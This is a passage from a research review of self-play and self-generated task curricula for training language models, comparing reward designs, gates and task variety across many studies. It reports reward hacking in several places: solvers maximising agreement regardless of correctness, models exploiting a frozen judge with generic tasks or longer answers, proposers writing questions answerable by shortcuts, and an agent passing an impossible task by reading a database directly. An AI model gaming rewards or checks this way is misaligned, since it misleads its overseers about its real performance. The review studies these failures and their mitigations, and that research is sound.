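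On Python, training collapsed without the gate, even when the reward was based on correct answers. With the gate, the solver learned whatever the reward, and it did nearly as well when its answers were never checked as when they were.

The collapse had two causes. With an intrinsic reward, the solver can most easily earn more by giving the same answer in all 16 attempts, whether or not it is correct. Once all the attempts agree, the reward is at its maximum and the gradient vanishes. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had reached almost 1, the largest possible value. Agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, so bad tasks earned more reward than good ones, and low reward did not limit their influence.

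With a grounded reward but no gate, training failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays decimals. The solver could not learn to predict such outputs, even from a correct answer key. The artificial language cannot produce programs like these, so its interpreter serves the same purpose as the gate, which explains why the grounded solvers did not collapse there. They did not clearly improve either, since 0.50 and 0.58 are both within sampling error of the starting score on a test of 150 problems. The gains with the gate on were also small in this language, but the two collapses were far too large to be due to chance.

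### Faster collapse with a better-informed proposer

Of the Python runs that had an intrinsic solver but no gate, the one with the grounded proposer collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They explain that a proposer with access to real outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which are the ones the solver can agree on most quickly.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the stable runs, in which the gate admitted only programs that ran and gave consistent outputs. The final scores do not support the paradox either. Both runs ended near zero on Python, and the run with the grounded proposer ended higher on the artificial language (0.38 compared with 0.18). The result is mainly useful as a warning that giving the proposer better information does not make up for rewarding the solver for agreement.

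### What happens when the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues also let the gate admit a fraction ε of the programs that failed its test, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. They found two thresholds. The first was at ε = 0.05, where the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy hardly moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. The second was between ε = 0.20 and ε = 0.40, where held-out accuracy fell from 0.651 to 0.004. At ε = 0.40, a broader average that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The average fell below its starting value only at ε = 0.70.

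They then tried a strict gate for 150 steps, followed by ε = 0.05. Accuracy matched the strict run's until step 400 but fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This loss is much larger than in the run that leaked 5% from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The paper gives a single result for each setting.

Wrong labels do less harm when the tasks are fixed than in self-play. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which training with a verifier that gave up to 15% wrong labels still achieved most of the gain from training with a perfect one. In self-play, a bad task also influences which tasks the proposer writes next, so errors can accumulate.

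A strict gate kept training stable but not productive. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver replayed old ones, and stopped rising after about step 440. By the end of the strict run with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool.

These experiments cover one model with four billion parameters, two tasks of the same form and one family of training methods similar to *Absolute Zero*. The gate also depends on running the program, so even when the solver learned from agreement alone, an outside check had already removed every task without a definite answer. R-Zero has no equivalent check for questions in ordinary language. It filters them by how often the solver's own answers agree with each other, the same signal that failed in the runs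 without a gate. The experiments therefore show only that unchecked answers can be enough when a reliable outside check screens the tasks.

### Different questions that exercise the same skill

Repetitive questions, as well as bad labels, contributed to R-Zero's decline. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that its questions increasingly repeated themselves, undetected by its repetition penalty. The penalty compares only wording, so it misses the similarity between a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles, which have almost the same solution. It also compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% over the comparison, even though the penalty was falling.

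Their method compares solutions instead of wording. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names, and another model converts the function into a vector φ(q). Questions with similar solutions get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors from every earlier round in a memory M and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

penalty = ½ [max cos(φ(q), e) − 0.5]₊ + ½ [mean cos(φ(q), e) − 0.25]₊

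Here e ranges over the vectors in M, cos measures similarity, and [x]₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages copies of a single earlier question, and the second discourages questions from an area that earlier rounds have covered heavily. In each round, 30% of the solver's training questions come from the memory, to limit forgetting.

With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on mathematics fell from 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse's average rose from 50.7% to 52.6% over the same rounds. With eight billion parameters, R-Zero fell only to 53.1%, well above its starting score of 49.2%, while R-Diverse rose to 56.5%. Removing the memory penalty lowered the smaller model's average by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

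R-Diverse still takes its labels from a majority vote, so these results show that repetition caused much of the decline. Wrong labels and repetition may also reinforce each other, because a mistake does more damage if the solver practises it in every round. Li and colleagues did keep the questions at a suitable difficulty. Each round's solver correctly answered close to 50% of the questions written for it, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The untrained model solved 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39.0% of the fifth's, so the questions slowly became harder.

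The two added models supply no answers, but they bring in outside knowledge about which problems are alike. The test was also short, with only 75 solver steps over five rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images and text without external data, gives similar evidence. It improved throughout its five rounds and reached an average accuracy of 56.6% in the last.

### A judge that learns alongside the solver

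*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has the longest run of improvement, at ten rounds. A third model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1. The solver learns to raise this score, and the proposer learns to write tasks on which the solver scores low. The solver then trains on the tasks whose answers vary most in score. Because a judge can grade any text, the method also works for writing and advice.

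A fixed judge stops being useful once the solver's answers are better than it can distinguish. Training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers whose order follows from how the system produced them:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the solver's direct answer.

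They tested these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It rated the solver's answer higher in 87.9% of the first kind of pair in the first round, and in about 66% later. The second assumption was mostly false at first. The assembled answer won 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half in the first three, but roughly 70% to 80% in later rounds. The system therefore improved even though the judge trained for three rounds on many pairs ranked in the wrong order.

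The table shows average scores for a four-billion-parameter solver, each at its best checkpoint.

| Benchmarks | Untrained | R-Zero | J-Zero, fixed judge | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven with checkable answers | 44.9 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Three without | 9.6 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The fixed-judge version matched the full method for about three rounds and then levelled off. Training the judge therefore helped sustain the improvement, especially on open-ended tasks. But the fixed-judge version still achieved about 80% of the full method's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Its judge was a reward model with eight billion parameters, twice the size of the solver, that other developers had trained to rank answers. J-Zero is "zero data" in that it needs no new tasks or labels, but its judge had already learned from preference data. R-Zero had no such judge, so comparing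 the two methods does not isolate the effect of the training loop.

### Documents as a source of answers

Another way to bring in information is to let the proposer read something that the solver cannot see. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the proposer passages from 20,000 web documents. It writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without the passage. The proposer earns most when the solver succeeds half the time:

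r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where v is the variance of the solver's results over eight attempts. One success in eight earns 0.37, compared with 1 for four.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without documents stalls. Mistakes in questions and answers build up as the model trains on them, and a proposer with no more information than the solver can generate few new questions. With documents, both the proposer and the solver kept improving. The step-200 solver correctly answered 55% of the step-200 proposer's questions but only 35% of the final proposer's. The final solver correctly answered 85% of the step-200 proposer's questions.

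The passage contains the information, but the model still chooses the answer, and no outside check confirms that it read the passage correctly. A document is therefore weaker evidence than a program's output, though the document's content does not depend on what the solver believes.

*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed collection with the open web. The system divides a subject into a tree of topics, checks new branches against Wikipedia titles, and searches the web for pages on the topic at the end of a branch. It estimates the share of each topic's questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and returns more often to topics where that share is high. The paper compares the three approaches on eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

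| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Both document-based methods beat R-Zero with every model, but by only 0.5 to 2.7 points. R-Zero itself gained 3.4 to 9.3 points over the untrained models, so much of the improvement on these benchmarks requires no new facts. It may come from answering more consistently or in the expected form. Documents matter more when the goal is knowledge of a particular subject. When WIST focused on medicine, an eight-billion-parameter model gained 14.8 points in that subject.

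Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used documents for tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries and plans. The proposer writes a task from a Wikipedia article. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same article, writes a list of criteria and grades the solver's answer against it. The solver does not see the article and has to search for what it needs. They state the condition for learning as

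I(G; d | q) > 0

where G is the list of criteria, d the document and q the task. The expression measures how much the criteria depend on the document beyond what the task already reveals. If it is zero, the document adds nothing to the grading that the solver could not infer from the task.

SCOPE raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on eight benchmarks from 24.4 to 30.9 after one round of training, 33.0 after two and 34.8 after three. Training on about 9,000 prompts from existing datasets, with criteria written by stronger models, reached 33.4. SCOPE also scored higher than this alternative with a second model, but slightly lower with a third. When the proposer was kept fixed, improvement stopped after the first round.

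The proposer and solver could still exploit the frozen judge. Unless the judge first checked that each task related to the article, the proposer wrote generic, unrelated tasks. Without a length penalty, the solver's answers kept growing because the judge tended to score long answers higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge's main weakness was in writing good criteria rather than applying them. SCOPE ran for three rounds, which is about when R-Zero's larger models began to decline, so its results do not show whether documents prevent a later collapse.

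A small amount of human-written data can play a similar role. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples. The solver trains on human-written and synthetic questions of medium difficulty.

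## Whether harder or more varied tasks help without learner feedback

Systems that write their own tasks usually make the tasks harder and more varied while also using the learner's results to influence which ones come next. If the learner improves, any of these changes could be the reason. An experiment can separate their effects only if all the tasks are valid and the runs differ only in how the tasks are chosen.

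### Four continuations of one training run

An experiment in *Trace2World* comes closest to testing this. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate their simulated phone apps. Training on 1,280 seed tasks from 40 apps raised its success rate on the paper's benchmark from 40.9% to 48.7%. The researchers then continued training from this checkpoint in four ways, each with two batches of 384 tasks, 20 training iterations and the same number of rollouts. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

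| Tasks in the continuation | Most actions per attempt | Success | Gain over the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, with learner feedback | 45 | 61.1% | 12.4 points |
| New tasks from the same generator, without feedback | 45 | 56.9% | 8.2 points |
| Seed tasks with different entities | 30 | 55.3% | 6.6 points |
| Repeated seed tasks | 30 | 52.2% | 3.5 points |

With learner feedback, each batch of tasks came about as follows:

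1. The generator combined the pages, items and actions of a validated app into 576 candidate tasks, guided by the learner's weaknesses.
2. A check rejected candidates that needed behaviour absent from the recordings of the real app. It removed 77 candidates in one round and 90 in the other.
3. A stronger model, which stayed the same throughout, attempted the remaining candidates, and the system dropped those it found unsolvable.
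4. The current learner attempted each candidate four times. A candidate counted as carrying a *learning signal* if the standard deviation of its rewards was above 0.1. The generator could revise candidates that were too easy up to twice.
5. The system selected 384 tasks for training.

The two runs with new tasks used the same generator and the same limit on actions, so the 4.2-point difference between them is a fair measure of what feedback added. The gain without feedback was still about two thirds of the gain with it.

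The benefit of new tasks over seed tasks is less certain, because the runs on seed tasks allowed only 30 actions per attempt. In a separate check on the final policy, 15 extra actions led to success in only 18 of the 613 attempts that had run out of actions. The limit therefore matters little during testing, but training with longer attempts could still have taught the model something that shorter ones did not.

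About 76% of the tasks written with feedback carried a learning signal, compared with 46% of those written without it, or roughly 580 versus 350 per 768 tasks. Only about 14% of the valid candidates were revised, so the feedback helped mainly by changing what the generator initially proposed.

More training did not make up for the missing feedback. One control trained on all 853 valid candidates instead of 768, ran until iteration 54 instead of 52, and reached 57.8%. Another repeated the seed tasks until it had used as many groups with a learning signal as the guided run. It ran until iteration 79 and reached 54.3%, so the guided run's advantage over repeated tasks doesn't come just from having more of these groups. Neither control trained on new tasks made without feedback until they had supplied as many such groups as the guided tasks. A run that did this would show whether feedback makes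 each useful task more valuable or only makes useful tasks more common.

Feedback also made the tasks harder for this particular learner. Its solve rate on valid candidates fell from 41% to 29% over the guided rounds, while the stronger model's fell only from 71% to 66%. In an audit, people could solve 194 of the 200 accepted tasks, so few were impossible. The new tasks more often combined several pages, returned to something the learner had done earlier, or required it to recover when a condition failed. A generator told to write such tasks from the start might have achieved some of the same benefit without feedback, but none of the four runs tested this.

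### Deeper questions for search agents

Search agents answer questions by looking things up in a collection of documents, and the number of facts a question links together is a simple measure of its difficulty. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) build questions that link several facts by working backwards from the answer. In their example, the answer is the film *Cinderella*, which the system links to its director, Kenneth Branagh, then to his birthplace, Belfast, and then to Northern Ireland. The solver has to search more than once if the question identifies the director only by his birthplace.

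Raising the maximum number of links per question from three to four increased the solver's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 38.2% to 39.3%. More than half of that gain came from five more correct answers on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. The solver could also make four searches per question instead of three. The higher maximum may have affected few questions, because most valid questions had only one or two links even after the proposer's training. The proposer adapted to the solver in both runs, so the comparison tests the effect of raising the difficulty limit within an adaptive system.

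A second comparison changed the proposer's reward. The normal reward is four times the learnability, 4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate over five attempts. The replacement, 1 − p, rewards difficulty alone. With it, the solver failed all five attempts on 84% of the valid questions, compared with 44% under the normal reward, and its final accuracy was 36.0% instead of 37.6%. Like other error-based scores, 1 − p is highest for questions that the solver always fails, including faulty ones.

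### Proposers that stop adapting

Luo and colleagues also froze the proposer while the solver kept learning. Average accuracy reached 33.7%, compared with 38.2% when the proposer adapted and 21.8% before training. The frozen proposer gave about 73% of the full gain, similar to the share from new tasks without feedback in *Trace2World*. Fixed prompt weights also captured much of the gain from the Thompson-sampled curriculum. Almost half of the difference between the frozen and adapting proposers comes from Bamboogle. Without that benchmark, the average difference falls from 4.5 points to 2.7.

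Even this smaller difference combines the effects of adaptation and better question writing. Training the proposer raised the share of valid questions from 28% to 42% and cut the share that revealed their own answer from 21% to 2%. The proposer loses a full point of reward for each invalid question, so it could learn much of this without information about the solver. A proposer trained only to write valid questions would be a better control. A weaker frozen proposer, with three billion parameters and no instruction tuning, eventually made its solver worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to poor questions accumulating.

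When the proposer and solver share parameters, freezing the proposer can also remove training that helps the solver. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) trains a model to ask and answer questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts. Stopping the proposer's updates was one of five changes that each lowered accuracy on multi-step questions, by 4.1 to 14.7 points. But writing a question also involves exploring the graph, so the model loses that practice when its proposer role stops training.

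*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against rewarding a proposer for difficulty. The paper reproduces Dr. Zero, an earlier search agent whose proposer is rewarded according to the solver's success rate. With both models tested, the proposer wrote more than 80% of its supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and the starting passage usually contained the answer, a shortcut that the solver's success rate does not reveal.

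Their own reward measures whether a question needs all of its evidence. Let ℓ(A | q, c) be the average log-probability per token that a frozen model gives to the correct answer A, when it sees question q and passages c. The gain from the full evidence is

g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max_b ℓ(A | q, b)

where b ranges over the possible shortcuts: no passages, the starting passage alone, the results of one search, or any single passage from the chain. The proposer earns 3 · tanh(max(0, g)/3), plus a small reward for correct format. Suppose ℓ is −0.5 with all the passages. If the best shortcut gives −0.7, the proposer earns about 0.2, whereas if the best shortcut gives −3, it earns about 2.0.

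Qian and colleagues compared four ways of training a three-billion-parameter model on questions built from the same kind of linked facts. The average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

- 37.5% with the evidence reward;
- 34.3% with a reward for difficulty;
- 34.0% with both rewards;
- 30.6% with an untrained proposer.

Rewarding difficulty was better than leaving the proposer untrained, but adding it to the evidence reward brought no further improvement. This resembles the result in Self-play SWE-RL, where adding the solve rate to a reward for valid bugs helped only slightly. From the second round on, however, the previous round's solver, now frozen, calculates the evidence reward, so that reward partly reflects what the learner has already learned.

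The differences also depend on the type of question. The evidence reward, the difficulty reward and the untrained proposer all averaged between 44% and 46% on the three single-step benchmarks, but 31.5%, 26.7% and 20.0% respectively on the four multi-step benchmarks. Better training questions therefore helped with the multi-step skill they were supposed to exercise, but hardly at all with simpler questions.

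### Different settings, same behaviour

Some variety is necessary, since repeated questions contributed to R-Zero's decline. But adding more settings does not necessarily vary what the learner does. Finding a passenger's number and using it to look up a booking is much the same as finding a customer's number and using it to look up an order. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the patterns in public records of tool use into 100 behaviours, such as passing a result from one tool to another or recovering from an error. Its generator first chooses a combination of behaviours, then writes a task that requires them.

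One study tested variety by training Qwen3-8B on demonstrations from a stronger model. The first four training runs had no behavioural targets. BFCL and τ²-Bench are public benchmarks of tool use.

| Training data | Environments | Tasks | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.9% | 30.0% |
| No behavioural targets | 100 | 4,000 | 42.4% | 22.6% |
| No behavioural targets | 400 | 4,000 | 43.4% | 20.5% |
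| No behavioural targets | 200 | 8,000 | 45.1% | 22.5% |
| No behavioural targets | 400 | 16,000 | 45.6% | 24.3% |
| Behavioural targets | 100 | 4,000 | 48.5% | 44.8% |

Quadrupling the number of environments while keeping the number of tasks fixed raised one score by a point and lowered the other by two. Increasing tasks and environments together helped more, but the gains on BFCL soon levelled off, and the τ²-Bench score stayed below its starting value. The version with behavioural targets did far better with the smallest dataset, and it used no learner feedback at this stage. It also kept only demonstrations that showed the intended behaviours, so part of its lead may come from this filter.

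Other experiments found steadier benefits from scale. Adding environments kept helping in RLVE, and adding tasks helped in Self-Challenging Agents and GUI-GENESIS. One possible explanation is that RLVE's hand-built environments pose different kinds of problems, while those written by one language model may repeat a few patterns.

The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, came to a similar view while developing Occamy-1.0, a model for office work with files and business software. They kept tasks on which a stronger model clearly outscored a weaker one. Tasks from a single template could look different but pose essentially the same problem, so the team measured variation by counting how many of four components differed between tasks: the files, the state of the software, the wording of the request and the grading criteria. This count predicted the share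 of useful tasks much better than the difficulty level assigned to each task.

The Accio Team present this as a practical lesson, without figures or a controlled training run, and a score gap between two models is only indirect evidence that a third will learn from the task. Still, the lesson fits the results from BehaviorPilot. It is also a reason not to treat a difficulty label as a measure of quality, since very hard tasks and impossible ones can both produce low scores from every model.

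### Spending new tasks on weak behaviours

Once BehaviorPilot has covered the behaviours evenly, it can use learner feedback to decide where more tasks are needed. After each round, the learner attempts 50 validation tasks for each behaviour. If s_k is its success rate on behaviour k and B is the number of new tasks, behaviour k receives

Q_k = B · (1 − s_k) / Σ_j (1 − s_j)

With only two behaviours, at 90% and 60% success, the weaker one would receive four fifths of the new tasks.

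Huang and colleagues compared this rule, which sets quotas by failure rate, with equal quotas and random ones. All three versions started from the same 4,000 tasks and added about 2,000 in each of three rounds. The average score on the two benchmarks rose from 46.7% to 51.5% with failure-rate quotas, 48.2% with equal quotas and 47.4% with random ones. Feedback therefore accounts for about 3 to 4 points, while adding about 6,000 tasks without feedback raised the average by at most 1.5 points.

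Individual scores varied widely between rounds. With failure-based quotas, success on τ²-Bench's airline tasks fell from 51.9% to 34.0% in one round and then rose to 44.2%. Most of the lead that failure-based quotas had over equal quotas on BFCL came from one category, in which the tool the agent needs is missing. Failure-based quotas also required more computation for the same number of training tasks, because measuring the failure rates took 5,000 validation tasks per round, more than twice the number of new training tasks.

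Failure rate is the raw-error score that performed badly in some earlier reinforcement-learning experiments. It is safer here because the rounds use supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's demonstrations of each task. The learner can therefore improve even on a behaviour it never gets right, which it could not do under GRPO. When Huang and colleagues later applied GRPO to the resulting model, its BFCL score rose slightly to 53.3%, but its τ²-Bench score fell from 50.7% to 48.1%.

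### Writing variations from the learner's attempts

Other systems start from individual tasks that the learner has attempted. DreamGym, from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trains agents inside an environment that a language model imitates in text. Given the agent's action, the model reasons about the likely consequence, then writes the next state and assigns the reward. The same model writes new tasks:

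1. The agent attempts each task several times.
2. The system calculates the variance of the rewards, which is the measured learnability if they are all-or-nothing.
3. The model writes harder variations of the tasks with the highest variance.
4. The new tasks join the training set, up to a fixed share of each iteration, so the original tasks remain well represented.

Without task generation, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites. The second drop is about ten tasks. This ablation removes both the new tasks and the feedback that guides them. A fairer test of feedback would have the model write variations of randomly chosen tasks, as in the static run of *Trace2World*.

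WebRL, another system for training web agents, has agents generate new tasks from earlier attempts (*WEBSERV*, 2025). The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies that these are failed attempts. Starting from failures can reveal weaknesses that DreamGym would ignore, because a task with no successes has zero variance. It is also riskier, since a variation of an impossible task may be impossible too.

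An agent can get mixed results on a task even if the task is impossible to complete as intended. Chen and colleagues treat variance above zero as a sign that a task is feasible, but in DreamGym a language model decides whether each attempt succeeded, so inconsistent judgements could also produce variance. With real tools, an agent can still succeed by cheating. The Accio Team describe a task that was impossible because the intended tool did not work, yet an agent could pass some of its 16 attempts by reading the service's database directly. A curriculum that selects tasks by solve rate would choose this task and reinforce the exploit. To prevent this, the team apply the same access restrictions and audits when selecting tasks as they do during training.

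### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "one" under training runs means the paper gives a single result for each setting. BehaviorPilot's scores are averages over four runs, which appear to be test runs rather than training runs.

| Study | What varied | What stayed equal | Effect on success | Training runs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Learner feedback to the generator | Generator, rollouts, action limit | 56.9% → 61.1% | Three | New tasks, mostly in the training apps |
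| Wang and colleagues | Repeated seeds or new tasks without feedback | Rollouts, but not the action limit | 52.2% → 56.9% | Three | Same |
| Luo and colleagues | Frozen or adapting proposer | Starting models, search system | 33.7% → 38.2% | One | Public questions, same kind of search |
| Luo and colleagues | Up to three or four links | Starting models, but not the search limit | 38.2% → 39.3% | One | Same |
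| Qian and colleagues | Difficulty or evidence reward | Source of linked facts, solver | 34.3% → 37.5% | One | Public questions, same kind of search |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 or 400 environments | 4,000 tasks | 42.4% → 43.4% and 22.6% → 20.5% | One | Public tool-use benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal or failure-based quotas | Starting data, number of tasks | 48.2% → 51.5% | One | Same |
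| Chen and colleagues | Task generation off or on | Rest of the system | 57.3% → 63.9% and 7.3% → 13.3% | One | The environments that the training imitates |

In the studies that tested learner feedback directly, its estimated benefit was roughly three to five points. They used different models, benchmarks and forms of feedback, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Only *Trace2World* repeated training with several seeds. An adaptive system also outperformed a fixed pool in SPADE's ablations, but these did not isolate the effect of adaptation.

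### Unfamiliar tests

Feedback had a slightly smaller effect when Wang and colleagues tested their models on MobileGym, a hand-built set of simulated apps from another team. The guided run reached 25.2% and the run without feedback 22.2%, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.2 and 1.3 points. The checkpoint before both runs scored 15.8%, so the new tasks without feedback again produced about two thirds of the guided run's gain.

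The later training helped less on real phones. On 100 tasks, the model was 15.7 points above its starting score after practising the seed tasks and 16.3 points above it after both guided rounds. This 0.6-point gain is well within the variation between seeds, although the same rounds added 12.4 points on the main benchmark. The use of real phones does not fully explain the difference, since the guided rounds added only 2.0 points on simulated versions of the same tasks. The tasks were all ordinary workflows in apps from the training set, or variations of them, which may leave little room for the more complicated guided tasks to help. However, success on similar kinds of task in the main benchmark rose by 11 to 14 points.

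Other adaptive systems have also transferred unevenly. Agents that DreamGym trained on WebShop did better on WebArena than models fine-tuned on WebArena, and the same was true with the two environments swapped. But skills from either website environment carried over poorly to ALFWorld, a simulated household. In BehaviorPilot's comparison of tool-use models, the eight-billion-parameter SPADE model averaged 24.3% on three benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B without further training averaged 27.8%. SPADE had raised scores on the benchmarks in its own paper.

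Training on a large fixed collection of tasks can transfer well without adapting the tasks to the learner. *WebGym* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter visual web agent on 292,092 tasks from 127,645 websites. About 80% of the tasks were easy, and some were made by splitting harder tasks so that the agent would succeed more often. Training on this mostly easy pool raised the agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks from websites not used in training. However, the test sites required similar kinds of work to the training sites, and the total gain does not isolate the effect of the number of training sites.
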